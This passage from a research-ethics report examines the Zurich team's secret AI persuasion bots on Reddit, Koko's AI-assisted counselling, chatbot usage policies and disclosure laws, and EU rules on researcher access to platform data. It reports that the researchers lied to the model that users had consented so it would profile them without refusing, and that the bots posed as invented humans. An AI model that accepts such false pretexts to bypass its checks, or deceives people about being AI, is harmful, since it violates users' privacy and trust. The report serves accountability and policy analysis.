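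The researchers also lied to the AI. Their prompt for profiling Reddit users claimed that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. None of the users had consented. Presumably the team feared that the model would otherwise refuse. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt at length. The information the model inferred included ethnicity and politics, which privacy law treats as especially sensitive. The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* reports that Matt Hodgkinson, of the Directory of Open Access Journals, found the false claim of consent ironic.

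The ethics committee raised concerns about the study in advance. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee reviewed the project in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee called this study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The Atlantic reported that the committee first heard of the study in April 2025, but the approval number, 24.04.01, fits the earlier date.

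The team broke the platform's rules and told participants nothing until it had finished. It may also have changed the study after the review. The moderators said in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers had then switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it. A US researcher would have needed a review board's permission for that change. Under Zurich's system, the team may have been able to decide for itself that it didn't need to ask.

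### The defence, and the replies to it

The researchers' main argument was that "an unaware setting was necessary". Earlier studies had mostly paid people to take part in artificial conversations, where knowing that someone may be trying to persuade them may put people on their guard, and real propagandists won't warn anybody. The team added that members of this forum had asked for arguments against their views, that the bots wrote a tiny share of its roughly 7,000 daily posts, and that none of the comments advocated harmful positions. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* covers an email in which they argued that the benefits outweighed the risks. They also said that the ethics committee had approved their approach and accepted that asking for consent beforehand was impractical.

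Some of this is reasonable. Asking each poster for permission would have spoiled the experiment, and reading another counterargument carries little risk on a forum devoted to them. If researchers always needed a platform's permission, companies could block studies that might embarrass them.

But the team could have asked the moderators without alerting individual members. The moderators said they would have refused this study, although they had helped other researchers. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, one moderator said the group was happy to provide data and help, especially to people who approached them beforehand, but would not accept anyone manipulating members. A likely refusal doesn't make it impracticable to ask. The team could also have recruited participants and hidden only the persuasion, much as *Eight weeks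 of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) later did with a custom-built chatbot. That would have been slower and a little less realistic.

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, so it didn't need to post there. This method is kinder to the forum, but it can't show whether a post's author would have awarded the AI a delta.

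They also argued that the experiment had harmed the community, not just the people who received replies. Members come to the forum to argue with other people, and now they had reason to doubt that they were. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if people stopped trusting that the other side was human. This is the most serious harm in the case, and a review that considers each participant separately can easily miss it. Most people who received a bot's reply probably lost very little by reading it, but a loss of trust would affect a forum shared by 4 million members.

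Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said it violated academic and human rights norms and Reddit's user agreement. Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities for more than two decades, told The Atlantic it was the worst violation of internet research ethics she had ever seen. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, thought it was much worse than Facebook's emotional contagion study. Facebook's study affected far more people, but it hid real posts by users' friends, while the Zurich bots posed as invented people and talked to users directly.

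Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told the Washington Post that he felt violated, but also that the researchers were probably well-meaning and right about the challenge AI poses. Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist, explained the ordinary rule in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She said that people who take part in a study are providing a service, so researchers have to inform them about the risks even when those are low.

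A US board might have accepted that the study carried minimal risk and that asking each participant for consent would have ruined it. The condition about participants' rights and welfare would have been much harder to meet, given the false identities, the profiling and the broken rules.

### The warning, the apology and the unpublished paper

In March 2025 the team disclosed the experiment to the moderators, as planned. It had expected to debrief the forum and seemed surprised by the moderators' anger. The moderators filed a complaint with the university, asking it to apologise, investigate how the experiment was approved and oppose publication. They waited for an answer before telling members on 26 April, so most of the people in the experiment learned of it from the moderators, weeks after it had ended.

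The university's first response was a fairly mild one, a formal warning to the principal investigator. It told the moderators that suppressing publication would be disproportionate because the project had yielded important insights at minimal risk, and that the committee had no legal power to block publication.

This position lasted only a few days after the story became public. Lee announced that Reddit was preparing "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers, and that it had banned all their accounts. By the end of April, the university said the researchers had themselves decided not to publish. The researchers later offered a "full and deeply felt apology". Their names have not been officially released, and one of them told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

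The moderators had opposed publication to discourage other researchers from treating communities this way. But Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft, so people can still cite its striking figures. With the paper unpublished, the full data and methods needed to check them may never appear.

The university also disputed that the experiment was its own. It told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that no Zurich researchers or students were involved while it ran. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning, unless the warning went to someone else or concerned the original application. If the university is right, its committee had reviewed a study that nobody at the university then ran, and it's unclear who was supposed to supervise the team. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned by reports of profiling but had not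 opened a formal investigation, because she first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals.

The university promised an internal investigation, and its ethics committee said it would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments. The university does not appear to have published a report of the investigation. Its guide of September 2025 still allows group applications and contains nothing about consulting online communities, so if the committee now coordinates with them, it does so through its checklist or its own practice. Reddit says it has refined its tools for detecting fake accounts. It doesn't appear to have sued anyone, and the outcome of its legal demands is not public.

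Other researchers worried that the scandal would lead to restrictions on their own work. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network of people who study technology companies from outside, called the experiment unethical without qualification in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025). It also noted that after earlier scandals, including Facebook's contagion study, companies had cited fears of unethical research when they restricted outside researchers, while continuing to experiment on users themselves. It thought companies were probably running many more unethical AI experiments with even less oversight, though it gave no examples.

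## What rules apply to third parties that deploy someone else's AI?

The team behind the Reddit bots answered to a university ethics committee, but it was also a third-party deployer because its bots ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Many start-ups, shops and charities also deploy someone else's model, but they have no university overseeing them and can usually test a chatbot on their customers without anyone's approval. The main constraints are their contract with the model's developer and some laws that require them to tell people they are talking to a machine.

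### A chain of contracts

A start-up that builds a companion app on another company's model accepts that company's usage policy, and the app's users accept the start-up's terms of service. If the app manipulates people, the model maker can end the start-up's access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, allows Anthropic to warn anyone it suspects of a violation, or to limit, suspend or terminate their access. But a manipulated user generally can't enforce that policy, because the start-up made its promise to Anthropic and not to the user.

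The maker also has to notice the problem. It may be able to monitor the messages that pass through its model, but it doesn't normally know how the start-up has divided its users or what outcome the start-up is measuring. A maker that lets people download its model, as Meta did with Llama, can't cut off access.

OpenAI used to review developers' applications in advance. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), the company stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022. In November it stopped requiring them to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead. The old review was probably the closest thing deployers have had to an ethics board, although OpenAI made money from the applications it approved.

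### What the model makers' policies forbid

OpenAI's current policy took effect on 20 November 2026, and Anthropic's on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and much shorter.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed bots | Bans deceit and impersonation, but has no explicit rule that a bot must identify itself | Chatbots for the public must disclose that they are AI, at the start of each session or in the interface | Bans claiming that a human alone created AI content, in order to deceive |
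| Persuasion | Bans manipulation, political campaigning and lobbying | Bans manipulative techniques that impair people's decisions, and concealing who sponsors a political message | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes, in order to deceive |
| Vulnerable users | Bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities; advice that requires a licence needs a licensed professional's involvement | Bans abusive practices that exploit age, disability or circumstances; a qualified person must review individual medical advice, including treatment for mental illness | Bans content that facilitates self-harm, and misleading claims of expertise in health |
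| Research | Allows research within the policy's limits, with case-by-case exceptions for approved partners | No general exception | May make exceptions for scientific work or large public benefits |

Despite its ban on campaigning, OpenAI lets political campaigns use its models to draft speeches that a person will deliver, so the company seems mostly concerned about AI that persuades people directly.

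The Reddit experiment would break several of these rules today. Anthropic forbids fake personas that convince people they are talking to a human. OpenAI forbids inferring sensitive attributes about individuals, and the personalised bots inferred people's ethnicity and politics. To repeat the study with OpenAI's models, a team would have to ask the company for an exception.

But none of the three policies mentions A/B tests or requires a deployer to get users' consent to an experiment or have anyone review it. They restrict what a chatbot may do to a user, so a start-up that may give a flattering chatbot to everyone may also give it to a random half of its users. This position is close to Meyer's defence of A/B tests, though the companies may never have considered the question.

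### Koko's AI-assisted counselling

Koko is a mental health nonprofit whose users ask each other for emotional support. In October 2022 it let people writing replies generate a draft with OpenAI's GPT-3, then edit, send or reject the draft. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, described the results on Twitter on 6 January 2023.

Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) quotes Morris's account that the AI had helped write more than 30,000 messages for about 4,000 people. He said users rated these messages significantly higher than those humans wrote alone, and response times halved. But he added that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine ..."

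Many readers took this to mean that Koko had secretly sent AI-written messages of support to people in distress and told them later. Luke Stark, who studies information and media at Western University in Ontario, objected to deceiving potentially vulnerable people and to the apparent lack of ethics review. The linguist Emily Bender asked who would be accountable if the AI suggested something harmful. Koko had promised users "real people who truly get you". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Koko said that most of the 2 million people who had used its services were adolescents.

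Morris replied that he had worded the thread badly. He told Gizmodo, in *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, that the "people" who had learned about the machine were himself and his team. Koko had explained the bot to users when they joined, and each AI-assisted message carried the note "written in collaboration with kokobot". Canadian Healthcare Technology quotes another tweet in which he called the feature opt-in. He also argued that a university would have classed the test as exempt because it involved no deception or added risk and Koko collected no identifying information.

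If the note appeared on every message, the accusation that Koko hid the bot is mostly wrong. But the note didn't tell people they were part of a test. Morris said recipients could decide whether to read a message marked this way. That is a poor choice to give someone who has just asked for help, because declining means leaving the answer unopened.

His argument about exemption is weaker. At a university, someone other than the researcher normally decides whether a study is exempt, and the federal exemption for benign behavioural interventions covers only adults. But Koko was not a university, and Gizmodo reported that it neither needed nor received a review board's approval.

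A board might also have questioned the design. Morris didn't describe random assignment, and the people writing replies chose whether to use GPT-3. If they used it mainly for the easier requests, the AI-assisted replies could have earned better ratings for that reason alone. The test therefore exposed people to some risk without showing whether the AI improved the replies.

Koko dropped the feature after a few days because the messages "felt kind of sterile". Morris told Gizmodo that he had posted the results to be transparent and that he shouldn't have tried to discuss the matter on Twitter. As with Facebook in 2014, the public learned of the test only because the organisation chose to talk about it. John Torous, a psychiatrist who criticised the test, said that failed experiments in digital mental health tend to go unpublished.

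### Laws that make bots identify themselves

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, anyone who provides an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that those people know from the start that it is AI, unless that is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Digital Omnibus, which became official on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), postponed other parts of the Act but not this rule for chatbots.

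In non-binding guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2026) treats a company that offers a chatbot under its own name as its provider. A start-up with a companion app would therefore normally have to ensure the disclosure itself, even though another company made the model. A shop that buys a finished support bot is only a deployer, and the bot's supplier has to build in the disclosure. Deployers have separate duties, such as labelling deepfakes.

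Article 50 probably wouldn't have covered Koko, because a human sent every message. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that to be covered, an AI must communicate with the person directly, not through a human intermediary.

The Act also exempts systems that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of a team studying whether people can tell an AI's speech from a human's, which wouldn't work if the AI had to disclose itself. Here, unusually, university researchers have more freedom than companies, since a start-up testing its commercial product can't claim that research is its sole purpose. Participants must rely on other safeguards for protection. According to a recital, or explanatory passage, reproduced by AI Act Explorer, researchers should follow recognised ethical standards.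 A team repeating the Reddit experiment in the EU could argue that its bots were exempt from Article 50, but it would still have to satisfy an ethics committee and comply with privacy law.

A narrower law that California passed in 2018 prohibited using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. The law would not cover a bot that pretended to be human only to comfort someone.

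California's newer companion-chatbot law covers more of these cases. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must remind users it knows are minors of this at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how often they referred users to crisis services. The law excludes bots that only provide customer service.

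None of these disclosure rules treats a deployment as an experiment, so a company that tells users at the start of every conversation that its chatbot is AI can still test different personalities on them without disclosing the test.

### How shoppers uncovered Instacart's price tests

Customers rarely discover a deployer's tests, because each customer sees only one version. Shoppers on Instacart, a grocery delivery service, discovered a pricing test by comparing the prices they saw. Instacart had bought Eversight, an AI testing company, in 2022. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, Eversight's technology let grocery retailers charge different shoppers different prices for the same goods. The retailers were therefore testing prices on customers with another company's software.

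Consumer Reports, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union investigated Instacart's prices. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) describes five controlled experiments in September 2025 with 437 volunteers. The volunteers chose the same products from the same store at the same time and took screenshots of the prices, but didn't buy anything. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) reports that 74% of the items had more than one price. According to the organisation's press release, *New Report Exposes Instacart’s Hidden Price Games*, some shoppers saw prices up to 23% higher than others did.

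The volunteers came from the organisations' own members and supporters, but a representative sample wasn't necessary to show that prices differed. The 74% figure is harder to generalise, because it applies to the items and stores the investigators chose.

Instacart replied that these were A/B tests, that they weren't based on personal information or changes in demand, and that they helped retailers see where to lower prices for everybody. The study's findings don't rule out random tests, which would also produce different prices at the same moment. But shoppers had a reasonable complaint even if Instacart was right. Meyer's defence of A/B tests doesn't apply here, because paying more for the same eggs is plainly worse for the shopper.

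Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025, within weeks of the report, and admitted that they had left "some people questioning the prices they see" (Fortune, 2025).

A chatbot test would be harder to catch this way. Two shoppers can compare a price at a glance, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, even if everyone has the same version. Volunteers would have to collect many replies and look for a pattern, such as some accounts consistently getting more flattery.

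### One change, three testers

Suppose a platform, an American university team and a start-up each want to know whether a more agreeable chatbot keeps people coming back. Each adds an instruction telling its chatbot to agree with users more often, and tries this on half of its adult users for a month. The university team recruits people to use its own chatbot, because it can't change the platform's.

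Neither the platform nor the start-up needs outside approval. One employee at the start-up could write the line and deploy it the same day, without telling the model's maker. The university team has to go through ethics review first, and the review board would probably want a plan for anyone the chatbot encourages to do something dangerous.

The start-up is the least likely to notice harm. With 5,000 users in two equal groups, it could reliably detect an effect of about d = 0.08 by Lehr's rule. If about a third of users return anyway, it could detect a rise of four percentage points in that share, but not serious harm to a handful of people. OpenAI released a sycophantic model in April 2025 even though it had far more users and its own expert testers.

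| | Platform | University team | Start-up with a rented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approve the test? | Nobody outside the company | Usually an ethics board, which may find the study exempt | Nobody in advance, though the model's maker can cut off access if the chatbot breaks its policy |
| Who must be told? | Users must know the chatbot is AI, but not that a test is under way; in the EU, a general line about testing in the privacy notice may be enough | Participants, normally before they start; if the board allows deception, usually afterwards as well | The same people as for the platform; the start-up needn't tell the model's maker |
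| What law applies? | Consumer protection, privacy and chatbot-disclosure laws, and the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation | The Common Rule if the study is federally funded, and often university policy if not; privacy law; the EU's AI Act exempts a chatbot built only for research | The same laws as for the platform, plus the contract with the model's maker |
| Who can see the result? | The company, unless it publishes or a regulator or court demands the data | The researchers, and everyone else if they publish | The start-up; the model's maker may hold some conversations but normally not the group assignments or return rates |

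## What data can outside researchers obtain from platforms and AI companies?

A company that tests a chatbot on its users normally keeps the results, and until recently it could refuse any outside request for them. Since October 2025, EU law has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest online services, including the results of A/B tests, but regulators had not approved any requests by mid-September 2026. American researchers still depend mostly on what companies choose to share.

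### How access became harder

In 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users from a Cambridge University researcher. The researcher's personality-quiz app had collected data from the people who took the quiz and from their Facebook friends, who had not consented. Facebook then restricted what outside apps could collect, which also cut off access for researchers who had done nothing wrong.

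Twitter remained fairly easy to study because academics could download millions of posts a month for free through its application programming interface (API), which lets software request data. The company ended free access in 2023, after Elon Musk bought it, and the "Pro" tier of the renamed X cost $5,000 a month. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a free tool that showed how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Approved researchers can use its replacement, the Meta Content Library. Goanta and Iamnitchi write in *If at first you don’t succeed* that TikTok's API for researchers is incomplete and full of bugs.

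These changes made it harder to see what people post. But researchers who wanted to know what platforms had learned about influencing people lost little access, because none of these tools had shown the results of a company's own experiments.

### Public and non-public data under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 40 requires these services to give data to researchers who study "systemic risks" in the EU. These risks include harm to elections, to children and to people's physical and mental well-being (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Many questions about AI influence would therefore qualify. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

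Researchers can ask for data in two ways:

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts and comments that anyone can see | What each user saw, how the service personalises recommendations, A/B test results |
| Who can apply | Independent researchers, with or without a university post | Researchers at a university or other research organisation |
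| Who decides | The company | A national regulator |
| Available since | 2023 | October 2025 |

The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, points out that applicants don't have to live in the EU. An American could apply to study how a platform affects Europeans.

Public data is of limited use for studying chatbots, because people's conversations with them are private. The public data that platforms give researchers is also incomplete. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe recording everything that Instagram and TikTok showed to test accounts during two elections, then searching for the same posts in the companies' research tools. Meta's tool left out 49.35% of the Instagram posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. For the posts it did include, it supplied only 100 of the 236 pieces of information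 that Instagram sends to a user's browser. The missing information included labels for AI-generated content, which would be particularly useful to researchers studying AI influence.

### Applying for the results of an A/B test

A university psychologist who wants the results of a platform's test of a warmer chatbot would use the procedure in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which fills in the details of Article 40.

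The psychologist first has to work out what to ask for. Companies must publish a catalogue of their data, but it needn't be complete, and she can request data that isn't in it. In a talk summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, described the catalogues so far as superficial. Since companies rarely announce their tests, the psychologist may have to guess that this one exists. She must also consider whether public data would be enough, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. The regulator handles most applications because most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

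Her application must then:

- prove that she works for a research organisation and has no commercial interest in the project
- disclose who is funding it
- describe the data and explain why she needs it
- set out the privacy and security risks and how she will deal with them
- commit her to publishing the results free of charge.

A researcher can submit her application to the regulator in her own country, but the regulator where the company is based makes the decision. If it approves her, she becomes a "vetted researcher" for that project only, and the regulator sends the company a formal request that sets the date and method of access.

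The company can object only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that handing the data over would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. If the company still disagrees, it can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator can decline to take part and doesn't have to change its decision.

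| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides on the application | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Company objects | 15 days |
| Regulator rules on the objection | 15 days |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

A company that used every step could extend the process to nearly eight months, even if the regulator met its first deadline. At the pace Meta updated its AI characters, any results the psychologist saw would probably describe a chatbot several versions out of date. She could still learn how warmth affects people, but too late to protect the users of that version.

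### Why researchers can't demand a new test

The right to request "the results of A/B tests" comes from recital 13 of the delegated regulation, but a recital doesn't create a duty by itself. The recital lists these results among the types of data that researchers can currently request, along with data about tests of new features before their release.

Article 40 and the delegated regulation cover only data that a company already holds, so a researcher can't use them to make a company run a new test. The European Commission's examples of good reasons for not supplying data include that the data doesn't exist. If a platform measured whether warmth brought people back but never measured loneliness, the psychologist can't ask for the effect on loneliness.

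She could partly get around this by requesting the group assignments together with the conversations, then using software to look for signs of loneliness, as OpenAI's researchers did with their own logs. Because the platform had randomly assigned its users, she could estimate an effect that the company had never looked for, using far more people than she could recruit herself. But requesting people's conversations is much more intrusive than requesting a table of averages, so the request would be harder to justify. The company might also argue that "data" in Article 40 means summaries. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, found that neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines the word, and that platforms favour a narrow reading.

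These rules could discourage companies from measuring harm, because a company that never measures loneliness has no result to hand over. The DSA partly offsets this by requiring the largest services to assess the risks they pose each year, including risks to mental well-being. A company could complete this assessment without running an experiment, but regulators might not find it very convincing.

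### The first applications

Goanta and Iamnitchi were part of a Dutch team of two computer scientists and a lawyer that applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The team wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of the three had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven points.

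The team's members worked full time at two universities, but they had failed to prove that they qualified as vetted researchers because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. They also hadn't provided enough information about their commercial independence or data security, justified the data and time periods they wanted, or explained how they could publish results without compromising privacy. Their data plans had followed the same standards as their successful grant applications. The Dutch regulator had also assessed the application, but its opinion wasn't binding.

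Goanta and Iamnitchi took much of the blame. They had applied before the regulators published detailed guidance, and had treated a legal procedure like a grant proposal. They now recommend involving a university's lawyers, privacy officers and security staff from the start. The advice is sensible, but it will be easier to follow at a large university than a small one.

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for social media data, and AI features were among the main topics. The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that, according to a Commission official, nobody had obtained access yet but regulators were getting closer to granting it. Regulators still hadn't approved any applications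 when Weller gave her talk on 16 September, almost eleven months after the portal opened.

It is too early to call the procedure a failure. Some of the Dutch team's mistakes were easy to fix, and the first approvals should show later applicants what regulators want. But 49 applications in nearly seven months is not many for a right open to researchers everywhere, and the amount of paperwork has probably put people off.

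### The fine on X

The Commission has enforced the rules on public data more firmly. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that €40 million of this was for obstructing researchers. The rest was for X's blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive, and its poor public archive of advertisements.

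For five months after the duty began, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. It later had three employees assessing them part-time, and in May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X rejected researchers because they lived outside the EU, and its terms banned them from collecting public posts automatically. The Commission decided that X couldn't require researchers to live in the EU, belong to an institution or pay for access.

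In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve researchers' access to data, which includes free access and faster decisions on applications. X has six months to carry it out. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, so the Commission clarified several points before accepting it. Bekavac and Palmieri note that X promised only "appropriate volumes of data" and did not define the phrase. X could therefore approve every applicant and still leave out half of what users see, as Meta's tool did.

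X and Musk are also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September 2026 the US government announced that it had applied to support them. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), this is the first challenge to DSA enforcement to reach that court. The department argues that the Commission exceeded its jurisdiction, and it objects to holding Musk himself and his unrelated companies liable. The court has to decide whether to admit the US to the case (Crofts, 2026, *US government seeks to back X in Digital Services Act appeal*). The Commission said it was ready to defend the fine and had plenty of evidence (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Members of a researchers' coalition have asked to join the case on the Commission's side.

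The American argument is mostly about who should pay, so the court could accept part of it without weakening researchers' rights. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) describes a separate case by Musk's company X.AI Holdings, which asks the court, among other things, to annul the decision only as it applies to that company. If the court annulled the whole decision, Article 40 would remain in force, but researchers would lose their best official statement of what it means.

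### ChatGPT and Reddit join the list

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox very large online platforms. All three must comply with the DSA's strictest duties by January 2027 (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). Those duties include giving vetted researchers access to data.

The EU designated ChatGPT a search engine under the DSA, which predates ChatGPT and has no category for chatbots. ChatGPT can search the web, and OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of its search function in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say that the new duties cover the search function. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, likewise concludes that the designation doesn't cover the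 conversational part of ChatGPT. On this reading, researchers could request data about people who ask ChatGPT for the latest election news, but not about those who discuss their divorce with it.

It may not be possible to separate ChatGPT's search engine neatly from the rest of the service. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that retrieves, combines and presents information from the web and other sources. The DSA also requires companies to assess risks from a service's "related systems". If OpenAI tests a warmer model, the change will affect search answers as well as other answers, so a researcher could reasonably argue that the test results concern the search engine. OpenAI could reply that the request is really about private conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission to answer many of the open questions as it supervises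 OpenAI.

The sycophantic April 2025 update to GPT-4o would make a good test case. OpenAI has never published the A/B test results that led it to release the update. The delegated regulation doesn't limit how far back requested data can go, so from January a vetted researcher could try asking for the results, if OpenAI has kept them. The researcher would have to show that the results are relevant to a systemic risk in the EU, which shouldn't be hard because the chatbot reinforced people's negative emotions.

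Reddit's designation, based on 57.2 million monthly users in the EU, will let researchers who study AI persuasion in public discussions request public posts under Article 40(12) and apply for internal records under Article 40(4). Those records might show which accounts Reddit suspects of being bots and what happened in the discussions they joined. Studying AI on r/changemyview this way would be much less intrusive than using secret bots, as researchers did in 2024, but it couldn't show as clearly whether bots had changed anyone's mind.

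These rules mostly don't cover third-party deployers. A start-up whose companion app has a million users is far below the threshold, no matter how emotionally dependent on the app those users become.

### Privacy and trade secrets

During consultations on Article 40, platforms argued that their data was too sensitive to share with researchers, who might handle it negligently. Weller pointed out that the same companies regularly sell such data. Bekavac and Palmieri made the same point about X, which offered equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

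This is a good answer for public posts, but not for chatbot conversations, which people believe are private. And Cambridge Analytica got its data through a university researcher, so it isn't unreasonable to worry about academics.

The delegated regulation addresses the objection by controlling how researchers use the data. A regulator can require them to work in a secure processing environment, a computer system where they can analyse the data but not download it. Each researcher needs an individual login, and the operator records what they do. The regulator can consult the privacy authorities before deciding on these conditions.

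Nobody has to ask users for consent. The DSA legally requires the company to share the data, and that obligation is a sufficient basis under European privacy law, even for information about health or politics. As with OpenAI's analysis of its own logs, studying existing data without consent is easier to defend than running an experiment without it. But some people who confided in a chatbot would be unhappy to learn that a university had studied the conversation.

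Sharing the results of many A/B tests poses little privacy risk. For example, a table showing that users given a warmer chatbot returned 2% more often does not include anyone's messages. But averages can hide serious harm to a few users. To find the people whose delusions a chatbot had made worse, a researcher would probably need individual records, which are the hardest data to share safely.

Companies also have a legitimate interest in keeping test results from competitors, who could copy whatever worked. The Commission says commercial considerations can justify tighter conditions on access but not an automatic refusal. For example, a researcher can report that a warmer chatbot made people lonelier without publishing the instructions that made it warmer.

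The safeguards can make research harder to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that researchers may be unable to share the data with peer reviewers or with people who want to repeat the analysis. Outsiders would then have to trust the vetted researchers, though that is still better than having to trust the company.

### The US, the UK and voluntary releases

The United States has no equivalent of Article 40. Senators announced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2021 and introduced it in 2022 and 2023, but Congress has not passed it. Under the bill, researchers would submit proposals to the National Science Foundation, a federal funding agency, and platforms would have to supply data for approved projects. The bill was written for social media, so it might not cover a chatbot whose users see no posts by other people.

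The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers write regulations that would require online services to give information to independent researchers studying online safety. The Act itself gives researchers no right to data, and it leaves details such as who could apply and what they could request to the regulations.

Outside Europe, and for most AI companies even in Europe, researchers have to rely on what companies release voluntarily. Anthropic has published data on the kinds of work people do with its chatbot, Claude, in its Anthropic Economic Index series. OpenAI has published studies of how people use ChatGPT, and gave MIT researchers the accounts and conversations for their trial of the chatbot's effects on loneliness. These releases are valuable, and companies can share data voluntarily much faster than a regulator can order them to. Many researchers also collect conversations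 directly from users who agree to donate them.

But the company decides which questions to answer and can stop when the answers become embarrassing. The usage data, like any log of conversations, also can't show on its own how a chatbot affects people.

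## What may outside researchers do when a company's terms forbid it?

When a company won't share its data, researchers can try to collect their own through methods such as opening test accounts or scraping (using software to copy what a website shows). Most companies' terms of service restrict both. US prosecutors are unlikely to charge anyone just for breaking such terms, but the company can close a researcher's accounts or sue, and the threat alone has ended at least one project.

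### What the terms forbid

| | Automated collection | Fake accounts and undisclosed bots | Exceptions for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Needs Meta's permission | Facebook requires people to use their everyday names | Approved researchers can use the Meta Content Library |
| X | Needs X's written consent | Bans fake identities used to deceive | Researchers who qualify under the EU's Digital Services Act |
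| Reddit | Needs Reddit's permission | Allows pseudonyms but bans misleading impersonation | Non-commercial researchers can apply for data |
| OpenAI | Banned in ChatGPT, allowed through the API | Account details must be accurate, and nobody may pass off the AI's output as human | Case by case, for approved partners |
| Anthropic | Banned in the Claude app without permission, allowed through the API | Bans personas that convince people they are talking to a human | No general exception |

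OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set the rules on automated queries. Both companies sell access through an API, and OpenAI's *Business Terms* let customers extract data only that way. API access suits a researcher who wants to test a model, but it is less useful for learning what ordinary users receive, because the app may add memories of past conversations or hidden instructions, or run a version that the company is testing on some accounts. To detect an A/B test, a researcher would need volunteers to compare answers in the app itself, as Instacart's shoppers compared prices. A ban on automated extraction doesn't obviously cover answers that people copy by hand.

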